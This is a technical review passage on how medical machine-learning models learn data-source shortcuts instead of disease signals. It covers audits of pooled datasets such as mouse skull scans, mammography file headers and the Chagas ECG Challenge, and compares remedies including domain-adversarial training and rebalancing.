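The main practical limit of this comparison is that it requires confirmed labels from the place where the model will be used. Testing 1,000 people at 2% prevalence would find about 20 infections. With so few, the estimated age gap between infected and uninfected people would have a margin of error of about four years, so a true gap of five years could easily look like one or nine. Ordinary clinic records contain more cases, but they have verification bias if doctors mostly test older people, so the local sample has to be close to random.

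An association can also be much weaker in one place than in another. In the Geneva study, 26.2% of Bolivian participants were infected, compared with 4.4% in *Prevalence of Trypanosoma cruzi infection among Bolivian immigrants*, a study in São Paulo. The São Paulo figure may be lower because most participants were young adults and nearly two-thirds came from one Bolivian department, La Paz. Ghilardi and colleagues warn that their questions may work less well in regions with other insects, or where people catch the parasite from contaminated drinks. Associations can change over time too. Reyna and colleagues expect efforts to reduce transmission to lower the prevalence in Brazil, and if fewer children catch the infection, its link with age should become stronger.

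People who come forward for screening may also differ from the local population. De Jesus and colleagues report that 78.4% of participants at the heart-screening event in Feira de Santana were women and that the median age was 57. An association measured in a household survey of the same city might not hold among these participants.

It is also hard to know how much a network relies on age, because age isn't a separate input that researchers can inspect. Matched test sets like the British one can reveal the dependence, but a network's performance on them falls whether it uses age legitimately or as a false sign of disease.

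Even a feature that passes the check may be a poor basis for screening. A clinic already knows its patients' ages and can ask about their houses and relatives, so an ECG classifier is useful only if it improves on that information, as the audio network improved slightly on the symptom questionnaire. Testing the oldest 5% of people for antibodies would find more infections than testing a random 5%, but it would find few of the younger patients, in whom the drugs are more likely to work.

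## How to audit a dataset and a model for label-source shortcuts

Researchers found most of the shortcuts described so far after a model did badly on data from somewhere new. They can find many of them earlier, using the training data, a record of each label's source and the model's predictions. The table lists the steps in one possible order, starting with those that take the least effort. Steps 1 and 2 don't involve the medical model, so a team can finish them before training one.

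| Step | What to compute | Alarming result | What the step cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tabulate | Positives and negatives by source and by label type | A source or label type with only one class | Whether a model uses the link |
| 2. Fit baselines | Score of a predictor given only the source, then of one given all recorded metadata | A score close to the model's | How much of the model's score comes from the source |
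| 3. Predict the source | Accuracy of a classifier that names the source from the input | Accuracy far above guessing | Whether the disease model uses the source |
| 4. Evaluate within sources | AUC separately in each source that has both classes | An AUC far below the pooled one | Whether the remaining signal is the disease |
| 5. Hold out sources | Score on a source left out of training | A large drop | Why the score dropped |
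| 6. Match or balance | Score on positives and negatives with the same recorded confounders | A fall towards chance | Whether matching also removed real evidence |
| 7. Shuffle labels within sources | Score after retraining on labels shuffled inside each source | A real score no higher than the shuffled ones | Anything about single-class sources |
| 8. Destroy the medical content | Score after retraining on scrambled inputs | An AUC well above 0.5 | Shortcuts that scrambling also destroys |

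### An audit of pooled mouse skulls

*Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) reports such an audit on 5,814 three-dimensional X-ray scans of adult mouse skulls from 23 studies in one public collection. Some of the mice were mutants, nearly all with an altered gene, and the rest were controls. The researchers trained a network to tell the two apart. On 422 test scans, half from mutants, it had an accuracy of 0.872 and an AUC of 0.927.

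Counting mice by study (step 1) showed that four studies of natural variation between mouse strains supplied 78% of the controls and no mutants, while some other studies supplied only mutants. The researchers then fitted a classifier that received only the name of each mouse's study (step 2). Its accuracy was 0.874, and the network, which received the whole skull, did no better.

The network's mistakes are better evidence that it recognised the studies than its equal scores, because a network that had learned real skull differences could also reach 0.87. It labelled 7 of the 158 controls from the strain studies as mutants (4%), but 36 of the 53 controls from studies that also had mutants (68%). A network that detected the effects of mutations should have done about equally well on both groups. Studies with both kinds of mice contributed about four mutants for every control, so "mutant" was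 usually the right guess for any mouse that looked as if it came from one of them. The network gave most of the misclassified controls a mutant probability above 0.99, so a different cut-off would not have helped.

The researchers also split the test set by whether each mouse came from a study with one class, where the study alone determines the label, or with both. The AUC was 0.992 for the 206 mice from single-class studies and 0.729 for the 216 mice from the nine studies with both classes. Even 0.729 is not a true within-source result (step 4), because it pools the nine studies and mostly compares mice from different studies. Only three studies had more than five test controls, and the AUCs within them were 0.85, 0.77 and 0.59.

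A second network identified which of 16 gene labels a mutant carried, with an accuracy of 0.848. Schuler and Schuler divide their audit into six checks. They report the first three for both networks and the last three only for the gene-label network.

| Check | Result for the mouse skulls |
|---|---|
| Tabulate labels by source | Every gene label came from a single study, and six were the only label in their study |
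| Fit a baseline on provenance alone | 0.874 against the network's 0.872 for mutants and controls; 0.720 against 0.848 for gene labels |
| Evaluate within each source | Only 32% of controls classified correctly in studies with both classes |
| Measure how much probability the network gives to labels from the sample's own source | 98.8% on average |
| Compare the errors with the labels available in the sample's own source | 18 of 20 errors were another label from the same study and mouse strain; random errors would give about 2 |
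| Look for the same error pattern in a second set of samples | Several patterns reversed |

The last three checks apply to problems with several labels, where a model's errors can wrongly suggest that it has learned real biology. Six of the 20 errors confused three genes from one family, Sprouty. A single study had bred all three mutants, on the same mouse strains, to compare them, so any classifier that recognised that study would confuse the same genes, even if it had not learned the anatomy these mutations share. The direction of the errors was no more informative, because the network tended to mistake Spry4 for the other two genes on the test set but Spry2 on the validation set.

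A standard method that used the positions of 94 points on each skull reached 0.829 on the full test set but fell close to chance in the studies with both classes, so neural networks were not the cause. The collection is an extreme case, though, and the researchers did not test how well the checks detect weaker links between label and source.

### Labels in the file header

A source-only baseline can find only recorded sources. Other details in a file may identify the source indirectly, so it is worth fitting baselines on those too. For example, *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* describes an attempt to predict heart attacks from the ECG machine's brand, software version, location and cart number.

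Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, applied this idea to six public mammography datasets. In KAU-BCMD, a Saudi collection, they predicted whether radiologists had rated a mammogram as normal or suspicious. Their classifier used only the image's width, height, total pixel count and aspect ratio, which are available from the file header without opening the image. The AUC was 1.00 on a copy the researchers already held and 0.979 on a public copy. In the researchers' copy, 1,552 of the 1,865 normal images measured 2,816 × 3,584 pixels, while nearly all the suspicious ones were below 600 pixels on each side. No normal image had the same dimensions as a suspicious one. Someone may have exported the two groups separately.

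Most teams resize images to the same dimensions before training. After the researchers resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, four simple measures of sharpness and contrast still predicted the rating with an AUC of 0.86 on their own copy and 0.85 on the public one. They suspect resizing cannot remove differences caused by how the files were originally exported, but they did not test this.

Under one proposed audit, a dataset must pass a test before anyone trains a model on it. The team specifies a few controls in advance, each a simple classifier whose input should contain no diagnostic information, such as the image dimensions, the texture measures or the part of the patient number that identifies a sub-collection. If any control reaches an AUC of 0.60, the team stops and investigates. The team also reports a classifier based on age, but its result never stops a study, because breast cancer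 really is more common in older women.

The 0.60 threshold is a judgement. Controls that scored near 0.5 had a standard deviation of at most 0.022 across repeated random splits, so 0.60 is well outside the noise. But 14 of the study's 24 control results fail at 0.60, compared with 16 at 0.55 and 10 at 0.70. For CBIS-DDSM, the collection of scanned films, image dimensions gave an average AUC of 0.654 over 20 splits. The AUC was below 0.60 on the official splits for its two parts, and the researchers chose to use the average after seeing the results. Because these films are cropped to the breast, their dimensions may also reflect breast size.

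A dataset can pass some controls and still be unsafe, as the researchers found with CMMD, the Chinese collection. Its texture control scored 0.63, which led them to look at its two sub-collections. Cancer was present in 51% of the labelled breasts in one and 98% in the other, so the sub-collection alone predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.78. They kept only the first sub-collection, which passed the dimension and texture controls. They later tested the serial number in the patient identifier as another control, and it predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.99 because the file lists patients in long runs with the same diagnosis.

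A network that receives only pixels can't read a serial number, but if the numbers follow the date of the scan, gradual changes in the equipment could have the same effect. The researchers did not check for this. They conclude that "a pass is not a certificate". All three work for a company that develops mammography software, and two are named on a pending patent for checking input data, so they have an interest in such tests. The header calculations are simple, and anyone with the files can repeat them.

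### Recognising the source

In step 3, the classifier can nearly always identify the source, so the test is most useful when the classifier fails. The Challenge organisers could identify most recordings' sources from their frequency content, and classifiers have identified X-ray machines and mammography collections almost perfectly. If a strong network cannot tell two hospitals apart, a disease network of the same kind, trained on the same prepared inputs, is unlikely to be using the hospital as a shortcut.

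When the classifier succeeds, a team still has to find out whether the disease model uses the source. One way is to change only the suspected feature and see whether the model's output changes. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes this for the view from which an X-ray was taken. The researchers trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) at ten strengths of association between view and effusion. They then used an image generator to redraw each test X-ray in another view and compared the classifier's outputs for the two images. As a control, they also flipped images or changed them slightly without altering the view. This exposed shortcuts that accuracy had not revealed. The method tests only features that someone thought to change, and it depends on the generator changing nothing else.

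### New sources and matched samples

A random split estimates how well a model will do on new records from the same contributors. It does not test whether the model detects the disease, which requires step 4, or whether it will work at a new hospital, which requires step 5.

A model can also fail on a held-out source for reasons other than a shortcut. When Schuler and Schuler held out one study at a time, the average AUC was 0.63 to 0.65 for their network and 0.54 to 0.65 for simpler methods. The AUC was lowest, at or below chance, on the study of the *Shh* gene. Mutants in that study have larger skulls than controls, whereas mutants in the other studies were smaller or about the same size, so a model that had correctly learned the effects of the other mutations would fail on it. Reyna and colleagues attribute the low scores on ELSA-Brasil to participants without symptoms. A good score on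 a held-out source does not rule out a shortcut either, because, as DeGrave and colleagues warn, the same shortcut may work in both the training and held-out sources.

Matching (step 6) keeps the sources but removes the recorded differences between positives and negatives. Schuler and Schuler selected 924 mice in 16 groups. Within each group, the mice came from the same study and strain and were at a similar stage of life, and each sex had as many mutants as controls. A classifier that used only these recorded facts then scored exactly at chance, and a team can run the same test to check its own matching. When Schuler and Schuler retrained the network on these mice, its average AUC within groups was 0.77 to 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the best classifier based on skull measurements. In two of the three training runs, the results were compatible with no difference between the two methods.

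Those AUCs suggest a modest signal within studies, but the mutations may not be its cause. The laboratory scanned the mice on three machines and did not record which machine scanned each mouse. If a study had scanned its controls on a different machine from its mutants, matching would not remove that shortcut. Matching also left only 924 mice, fewer than a sixth of the original collection.

Matching tests a model only when the label and the confounder are unrelated. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes a more demanding comparison, which scores each model on the original test set, a balanced one, and an inverted one in which 95% of the images have a combination of label and confounder that was rare in training. A model that ignores the confounder should score about the same on all three. A model that relies on it will do worst on the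 inverted set, sometimes worse than guessing.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, generalise this to a whole series of test sets, mainly for text such as clinical notes. They measure coupling between a label and two sources as

log α = log [P(positive | source 1) / P(positive | source 2)].

A log α of 0 means that the two sources have the same share of positives. For the Mount Sinai and NIH chest X-rays, with pneumonia in 34.2% and 1.2% of images, log α is about 3.35. The toolkit draws test sets with different values, and a steep fall in performance as log α moves away from its training value shows that the model depends on the source. This test requires a recorded source for every training record, and both positives and negatives in each source. SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL don't meet the second requirement, so the formula divides by zero.

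### Shuffling labels inside each source

Step 7 measures how well a model could score by learning the source alone. Suppose one hospital has 300 positives among 1,000 patients and another has 10 among 1,000. The team shuffles the labels within each hospital, which keeps each hospital's share of positives but removes any link between the labels and individual patients. The team then trains the model on the shuffled labels and tests it on held-out patients with their real labels. Any AUC above 0.5, apart from chance variation, must come from recognising the hospital.

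The team then repeats this with new shuffles, perhaps a hundred times. If the model trained on the real labels scores no better than the range from the shuffled runs, there is no evidence that it has learned anything about the disease. For the pneumonia networks trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images, the shuffled scores would probably lie near 0.86, the AUC from sorting images by hospital. The real network reached 0.931, so it had learned something beyond the hospital, but its gain over 0.86 is much smaller than its gain over 0.5, the AUC from guessing. Training a network a hundred times takes a lot of computation, so a team can instead keep the trained network's predictions and shuffle only the test labels. This tests whether the predictions are related to the disease within the hospitals.

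A real score above the shuffled range doesn't prove that the model detects the disease. If the emergency department uses its own X-ray machine and sees most of a hospital's pneumonia, shuffling labels within the hospital breaks their link to the machine as well as to the lungs, so the model could score above the range by recognizing the machine. Shuffling within each machine would separate the two, but that again requires a record of the machine.

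Schuler and Schuler point out that the test also needs both classes in a source. All 1,631 SaMi-Trop recordings are positive and all PTB-XL recordings are negative, so shuffling labels within each source leaves the training data unchanged. A network trained on the two datasets could therefore never score higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, whether it had learned the effects of Chagas disease or only which country a recording came from.

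### Scrambling the recording

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, estimate a model's performance at a new hospital without any data from that hospital. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model in the usual way and measure its AUC on held-out data.
2. Scramble every sample, by moving the pixels of an image to random places, reordering the voltages within each ECG lead, or shuffling the words of a text and the letters inside them.
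3. Train the same kind of model on the scrambled samples and measure its AUC on scrambled held-out data.
4. Subtract the scrambled model's advantage over guessing from the original AUC:

estimated outside AUC = ordinary AUC − scrambled AUC + 0.5.

A doctor can't read a scrambled X-ray, because scrambling preserves only how often each brightness occurs. The researchers reason that a model that still predicts the disease from one must be using something like the scanner's contrast setting, and that this won't carry over to another hospital. They tested the method on data from 207,487 patients. The table shows some of the results.

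| Training data | Outside data | Ordinary AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimated outside AUC | Actual outside AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, Kaggle | Researchers' own hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT scans for diagnosis | CT scans for treatment planning | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
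| Lung sounds, ICBHI | JUST | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, MIMIC-III | Researchers' own hospitals | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| ECGs, PTB-XL | LUDB, Russia | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Across the study's 11 comparisons, the estimate missed the actual outside AUC by about 0.05 on average, while the ordinary AUC missed it by about 0.17. However, the ordinary AUC was slightly closer in the two tests of the CheXpert model. Training on pooled X-rays from two hospital systems did not remove the problem, since a scrambled model still scored 0.61 on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert combined.

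The researchers also tested the scrambled models on scrambled outside data, where the average AUC was only 0.52. That supports their view that most of what these models learned was specific to one hospital.

The largest error was for the German ECGs, where the task was to recognise conduction faults and hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Hypertrophy often makes the spikes on an ECG taller, and scrambling the order of the voltages does not change their size, so the scrambled recordings probably still contained real evidence of disease. The scrambled model's AUC of 0.60 on the Russian data, the highest of any scrambled model outside its own hospital, fits this explanation. The Russian set had only 157 patients, but the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.62, was well above the estimate.

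The subtraction can also remove real performance. A scrambled AUC of 0.88 shows that a shortcut could produce that score, but not that the ordinary model uses the shortcut. The ordinary model might have reached 0.90 from heartbeats alone, without using the voltages that the scrambled model relied on.

In the Challenge data, scrambling would detect the zeros that pad short Brazilian recordings, because a third of the values would still be zero. It would miss shortcuts based on mains hum or on the difference in apparent heartbeat width that comes from the sampling rate, because both depend on the order of the values and would largely disappear. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a bias that leaves unchanged how often each value occurs, and suggest other ways of hiding the medical content, such as masking the lungs in an X-ray. The equivalent for an ECG might be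 to keep only the stretches between heartbeats, or only the frequencies near mains hum, as Dupont and Povinelli did.

Dong and colleagues suspected hidden differences between SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL and cited Ong Ly and colleagues' work, but they did not report a scrambled AUC. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) also cites that work and proposes an audit intended for any type of medical data. *ConfuseNN* (2025) describes a related test of three published population genetics networks, which kept the data and training as close to the original studies as possible and shuffled only the test data. Shuffling the test data shows which features a particular network depends on, which is what a team needs to know when checking whether its model is safe. A team choosing a dataset needs to retrain on scrambled data instead, because that shows what a network could learn from the dataset.

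### The verdict on the Chagas training data

For the Challenge, step 1 takes one small table.

| Source | Label type | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% | Self-reported | 6,444 | 329,177 |
| SaMi-Trop | Laboratory-confirmed | 1,631 | 0 |
| PTB-XL | Assumed | 0 | 21,779 |

Two of the three sources contain only one class. Similarly, all the laboratory-confirmed labels are positive and all the assumed ones are negative. Each source also has its own label type, so nobody can separate the effect of the labelling method from that of the hospital or country.

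A single summary number can hide this. Schuler and Schuler measure how much knowing the source reduces uncertainty about the label. For a share *p* of positives, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

In the mouse data, knowing the study removed 59% of the uncertainty about whether a mouse was a mutant and 69% of the uncertainty about its gene label. In the Challenge data, knowing the source reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.155 bits to an average of 0.128 bits, or by 18%. The reduction is small because 93% of the recordings come from CODE-15%, where the source gives little information about an individual label. In SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL combined, the reduction is 100%.

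The source-only baseline calculated earlier has an AUC of 0.63 on the full training set, so the data would fail Toufah and colleagues' 0.60 threshold. CODE-15% combined with PTB-XL would pass with an AUC of 0.53, even though every PTB-XL recording is negative. The AUC is low because PTB-XL supplies only 6% of the negatives. A team should therefore check the table as well as the AUC.

Step 3 gives a warning, as expected. Step 4 is possible only in CODE-15%, where it measures how well a model predicts what patients reported. Step 5 also fails, because holding out CODE-15% leaves a training set in which the source determines every label. Steps 6 and 7 can be applied only to CODE-15%.

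Whether the data are adequate depends on what a team wants to claim. SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL alone cannot support any claim about detecting Chagas disease. Besides the failed runs by Singstad and colleagues, *Predicting Chagas Disease from ECGs Using Simulator-Augmented DNN-Derived Abnormality Scores* reports a final classifier trained on that pair, using age, sex and scores for ECG abnormalities. It scored 0.037 on the hidden validation data, no better than random ranking. The full training set can support a claim about self-reported Chagas disease if the team measures its model's score within CODE-15%. Only the hidden data, in which each source has both classes and antibody results, can support a claim about infection. The organisers evaluated models within sources by scoring each hidden test source separately and averaging the results.

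### Why single-class sources defeat the audit

Suppose that 30% of SaMi-Trop recordings and 10% of PTB-XL recordings show a slow heartbeat. Chagas infection may slow the heart, or 30% of patients at the SaMi-Trop clinics in Brazil may have a slow heartbeat whether or not they are infected, perhaps because of their age or medicines. Either explanation would produce the same two collections, so no calculation on the data can show which is true.

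A group of uninfected patients from the same Brazilian clinics would distinguish the two explanations. About 10% of these patients would have a slow heartbeat under the first explanation and about 30% under the second. Medical knowledge can also help, since doctors know from other studies that Chagas disease damages the heart's conduction system, but this evidence comes from outside the dataset and covers only the features that doctors already know about.

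CODE-15% partly solves this problem by providing negatives from the same state, but only if SaMi-Trop and CODE-15% recordings would look alike when patients' health is the same. A team could test this by training a classifier to tell SaMi-Trop positives from CODE-15% positives. If the classifier failed, pooling the two datasets would be easier to defend. If it succeeded, it might be detecting either a difference in recording or heart disease, which is probably more common among the SaMi-Trop positives.

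The public SaMi-Trop files leave out the 144 people who had reported Chagas disease but had no antibodies. If the study still has their ECGs, adding them would give SaMi-Trop the negative cases it lacks. With 144 negatives and 1,631 positives, an AUC of 0.70 within SaMi-Trop would have a margin of error of about 0.04, small enough to tell a useful classifier from one that recognises only the source.

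## Training methods and dataset designs meant to prevent the shortcuts

Once an audit finds that the source predicts the label, a team can change the training so that the network gains less from recognising the source, or change the data so that the source no longer predicts the label. Challenge teams could not collect new recordings, so those that addressed the problem mostly changed the training.

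### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training rewards a network for detecting the disease and penalises it for keeping information about the source. The network has three parts. An encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the entry by Dong and colleagues. A disease head uses these numbers to predict the label, and a source head uses the same numbers to predict where the recording came from. Training repeats four steps:

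1. The encoder processes a batch of recordings, and both heads make predictions.
2. Each head adjusts its own weights to reduce its own errors.
3. The disease head sends a gradient back to the encoder, which is a list of the changes that would reduce the head's errors. The encoder makes these changes, so the disease becomes easier to predict.
4. The source head also sends back a gradient, but the program reverses its sign. The encoder therefore changes in the direction that makes the source harder to predict.

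Suppose one of the encoder's numbers rises with the strength of 50 Hz hum, and the source head has learned that a high value means Germany. An ordinary gradient would tie the number more closely to the hum, but the reversed gradient weakens the link. The source head then relies on some other difference between the countries, and the reversed gradient weakens the encoder's response to that too.

In effect, the encoder minimises

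disease loss − λ × source loss,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Teams usually raise λ during training, because the source head's early guesses are close to random and would distort the encoder. Dong and colleagues used the common formula λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where *p* is the share of training completed, and capped the result at 0.5. Without the cap, λ is 0 at the start, 0.46 a tenth of the way through and 0.99 at the halfway point. Nobody needs the source head after training.

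### The limit

The method fails when each source has only one label. Let Z be the encoder's output, S the source and Y the label. If the training succeeds completely, Z is independent of S, so P(S = s | Z) = P(S = s) for every source *s*. If the source also determines the label, then

P(Y = 1 | Z) = sum of P(S = s | Z) over the all-positive sources

= sum of P(S = s) over the all-positive sources = P(Y = 1).

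The encoder's output then contains no information about the label. With SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL, the disease head could do no better than give every recording a 7% chance of being positive, and its AUC would be 0.5. Any AUC above 0.5 on held-out recordings from these two datasets means the encoder has kept some information about the source. That information could be signs of heart damage, which is more common in the Brazilian patients, or mains hum, and the source head penalises both.

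Tan and colleagues derive a milder requirement that the model's output should not depend on the source among records with the same label. A network can meet this requirement and still use real signs of disease. But the requirement has no effect for SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL, because all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from the other. Even a network that detects only the country meets the requirement.

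### Three Challenge entries

Dong and colleagues, who competed as FjordNet, trained only on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL and saw this danger. They tried to avoid it by splitting both sources into normal and abnormal ECGs, using experts' annotations. This gave four classes, with 286 normal and 1,345 abnormal recordings from SaMi-Trop, and 9,514 normal and 12,285 abnormal ones from PTB-XL. The disease head predicted the class, and the final score was

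0.2 × P(normal, SaMi-Trop) + 0.8 × P(abnormal, SaMi-Trop).

Both sources have normal and abnormal ECGs, so the network can learn that distinction without recognising the source, but it cannot learn to distinguish infected from uninfected people this way. If the encoder hid the source completely, the two probabilities in the formula would always add up to 7%. The score would run from 0.014 for a clearly normal ECG to 0.056 for a clearly abnormal one, so it would rank people by whether their ECG was abnormal for any reason. This ranking would still be useful for screening, but it comes from the weights of 0.2 and 0.8 that the team chose by hand. The source head also works against this ranking, because 82% of the SaMi-Trop recordings are abnormal, compared with 56% of those from PTB-XL.

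The team chose the final model by looking for a high local score and a source head that performed poorly. If the held-out recordings came from the same two sources, these criteria conflict, because a model that separates positives from negatives also separates the sources.

*Detecting Chagas Disease from the ECG with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Haidamous, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry of the team DEbuggers, which trained the source head to tell CODE-15% from PTB-XL using only negative recordings. This is a sensible way to address the limit, because a source head trained without positive recordings can't learn to use the disease to identify the source.

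The team's labels probably undid some of the benefit. The team ignored the self-reports in CODE-15%, labelled every normal ECG there negative and treated the abnormal ones as unlabelled. It also relabelled 286 SaMi-Trop patients as negative because their ECGs were normal, although all of them had antibodies. Every labelled positive was therefore an abnormal ECG from SaMi-Trop. Among the negatives given to the source head, abnormal ECGs came only from PTB-XL, the German dataset, so the reversed gradient would have pushed the encoder to hide whether an ECG was abnormal, which is the main visible sign of Chagas disease.

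The final version scored 0.585 locally, 0.350 on the hidden validation data and 0.144 on the test data. The test score is the average of 0.279 on REDS-II, 0.104 on ELSA-Brasil and 0.050 on SaMi-Trop 3, according to Reyna and colleagues. A program that gives every recording the same output scores exactly 0.050, so something may have broken on SaMi-Trop 3. If the team had matched the median team's score there, its average would have been 0.206 and it would have placed about 21st instead of 34th. One possible cause is the team's test-time adaptation, which adjusted the network slightly on every hidden recording to make its predictions more confident. The network could have drifted over 53,444 recordings. But the team also entered the algorithm without this adaptation in a hackathon, where it scored only 0.150. Haidamous and colleagues suspect that they lost performance by keeping the weights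 fixed in ECGFounder, the pretrained network they built on.

Wang, Syversen and colleagues (2025), a team from Leeds and Cambridge, did much better with the same basic method in *Two-Stage Domain Adversarial Learning to Identify Chagas Disease from ECG*. They first trained the disease head on CODE-15%, which has both positives and negatives, and trained the source head to tell CODE-15% apart from several outside ECG collections, whose diagnoses they discarded. No label coincided with a source in this stage, so hiding the source removed little information about the disease. In the second stage, they trained on SaMi-Trop positives and on negatives from PTB-XL and the outside collections, where label and source coincide completely. The table compares runs in which they let this stage change the encoder, kept the encoder's output close to that of the first stage, or froze the encoder. All five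 runs used the same λ, and SEResNet18 is the smaller of the two networks.

| Network | Encoder in the second stage | Local score | Hidden validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEResNet18 | Free to change | 0.793 | 0.231 |
| SEResNet18 | Kept close to the first stage | 0.760 | 0.234 |
| SEResNet18 | Frozen | 0.627 | 0.338 |
| ECGNeXt | Kept close to the first stage | 0.793 | 0.294 |
| ECGNeXt | Frozen | 0.713 | 0.254 |

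Freezing SEResNet18 lowered its local score by 0.17 and raised its hidden score by 0.11, as one would expect if the second stage mainly taught the network to recognise sources. But the frozen ECGNeXt encoder did worse than the one kept close to the first stage.

The frozen SEResNet18 came seventh, with a test score of 0.250. It had the highest score of any team on ELSA-Brasil, 0.164, and found 46 of the 280 infected people, compared with 35 for the winners. With so few infected people, chance could explain that lead.

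| Team | Recordings given to the source head | Local score | Hidden validation | Test | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | SaMi-Trop (all positive) and PTB-XL (all negative) | 0.824 | 0.270 | 0.173 | 31 |
| Haidamous and colleagues | Negatives from CODE-15% and PTB-XL | 0.585 | 0.350 | 0.144 | 34 |
| Wang and colleagues | CODE-15% and outside collections | 0.627 | 0.338 | 0.250 | 7 |

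These scores can't show whether domain-adversarial training helps, because none of the three teams reports a hidden score for the same network without the source head. Wang and colleagues write that a stronger penalty improved their results, but no two of their hidden scores come from models that differ only in λ. In Haidamous and colleagues' local comparison, adding the source head raised TPR@5% from 0.731 to 0.765 but lowered the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, from 0.471 to 0.285. A local comparison is also a poor test of this method, which is meant to stop the network from using clues that work locally. Dong and colleagues' result is the easiest to interpret, because they used the method on data where removing all source information would have left the network nothing to learn.

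### Tests with a known shortcut

Researchers can test the method more fairly by creating a shortcut themselves. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* does this with chest X-rays from CheXpert, an American collection, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. The researchers selected training images so that sex and diagnosis matched in 95% of cases, and compared several remedies:

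- *Rebalancing* copies images with the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until all four combinations are equally common.
- *Adversarial training* uses a reversed gradient to hide the patient's sex.
- *Distance correlation* splits the encoder's output into one part for the disease and one for sex, and penalises any statistical dependence between them.
- *Mutual information* uses the same split but measures the dependence with an extra neural network.

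A similar experiment on retinal scans used an artificial image filter as the shortcut. The table gives the AUC on the ordinary X-ray test set and on the inverted sets, in which the rare combinations make up 95% of the images.

| Method | X-rays, ordinary | X-rays, inverted | Retinal scans, inverted | Training time on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 minutes |
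| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 minutes |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 8 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 minutes |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 minutes |

Adversarial training helped in both experiments, but on the X-rays it recovered less than half as much as rebalancing did. Its X-ray results also got worse when the link between sex and diagnosis was stronger than 90%, unless the researchers combined it with rebalancing. That fits the limit above, because hiding sex removes more of the information about the diagnosis as the two become more closely linked.

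Rebalancing alone did not remove information about sex from the part of the encoder's output reserved for the disease. A simple classifier could still predict sex from that part with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% when the researchers added distance correlation and 50% for guessing. The network may therefore still be able to use sex if the link between sex and the disease returns in another form.

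Tan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on text with their toolkit, which includes 19 training methods. In the training data, positives were about four times as common in one source as in the other. The researchers reversed this ratio in the test data. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the best one five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the methods most relevant here.

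| Method | Drug use, clinical notes | Death, clinical notes | Hate speech, online text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Dropping records to balance the sources | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Copying records to balance the sources | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Domain-adversarial training within each label | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

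Balancing the data did better than nearly all the more complicated methods, even though it meant dropping records and training on fewer. However, a worst-group accuracy of 0.47 for predicting death is still worse than tossing a coin. Each study also tested only one known shortcut with two values, whereas hospitals differ in many ways at once. Tan and colleagues point out that balancing becomes much harder when a confounder has many rare categories, because the rarest one limits how much data remains.

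All of these remedies need training examples that are exceptions to the shortcut. In the X-ray experiment, 5% of the training images had a rare combination that the researchers could copy, but a team that used only SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL would have no such exceptions to copy.

### Adding noise, cropping and shifting

Another approach is to add the suspected clue to recordings from every source, so that it no longer identifies any of them. Van Santvliet and colleagues, who won the Challenge, added mains hum to a random half of their training recordings. The hum was close to 50 or 60 Hz, had the same pattern in all twelve leads, and measured roughly 3% to 18% of the signal's amplitude. They also added ripples at two and three times the hum's frequency. A Brazilian recording could then have hum at the German frequency, which made hum a less reliable sign of the country. The other half of the recordings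 kept only their original hum, which still indicated the country.

Adding the hum may not have helped much. The network received its recordings at 100 Hz, a rate that can't capture frequencies above 50 Hz. If the team added the hum before resampling, a proper filter would have removed the 60 Hz ripple. If it added the hum afterwards, the ripple would have shown up as a false 40 Hz signal. The paper does not give the order.

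Cropping and shifting address the shortcut created by the zeros that pad short Brazilian recordings. The team cut every training recording to a random length between 5.65 and 10 seconds, shifted it by up to a second, and filled the gaps with zeros to make it ten seconds long. German recordings then had flat ends too, so a flat end no longer indicated that a recording was Brazilian.

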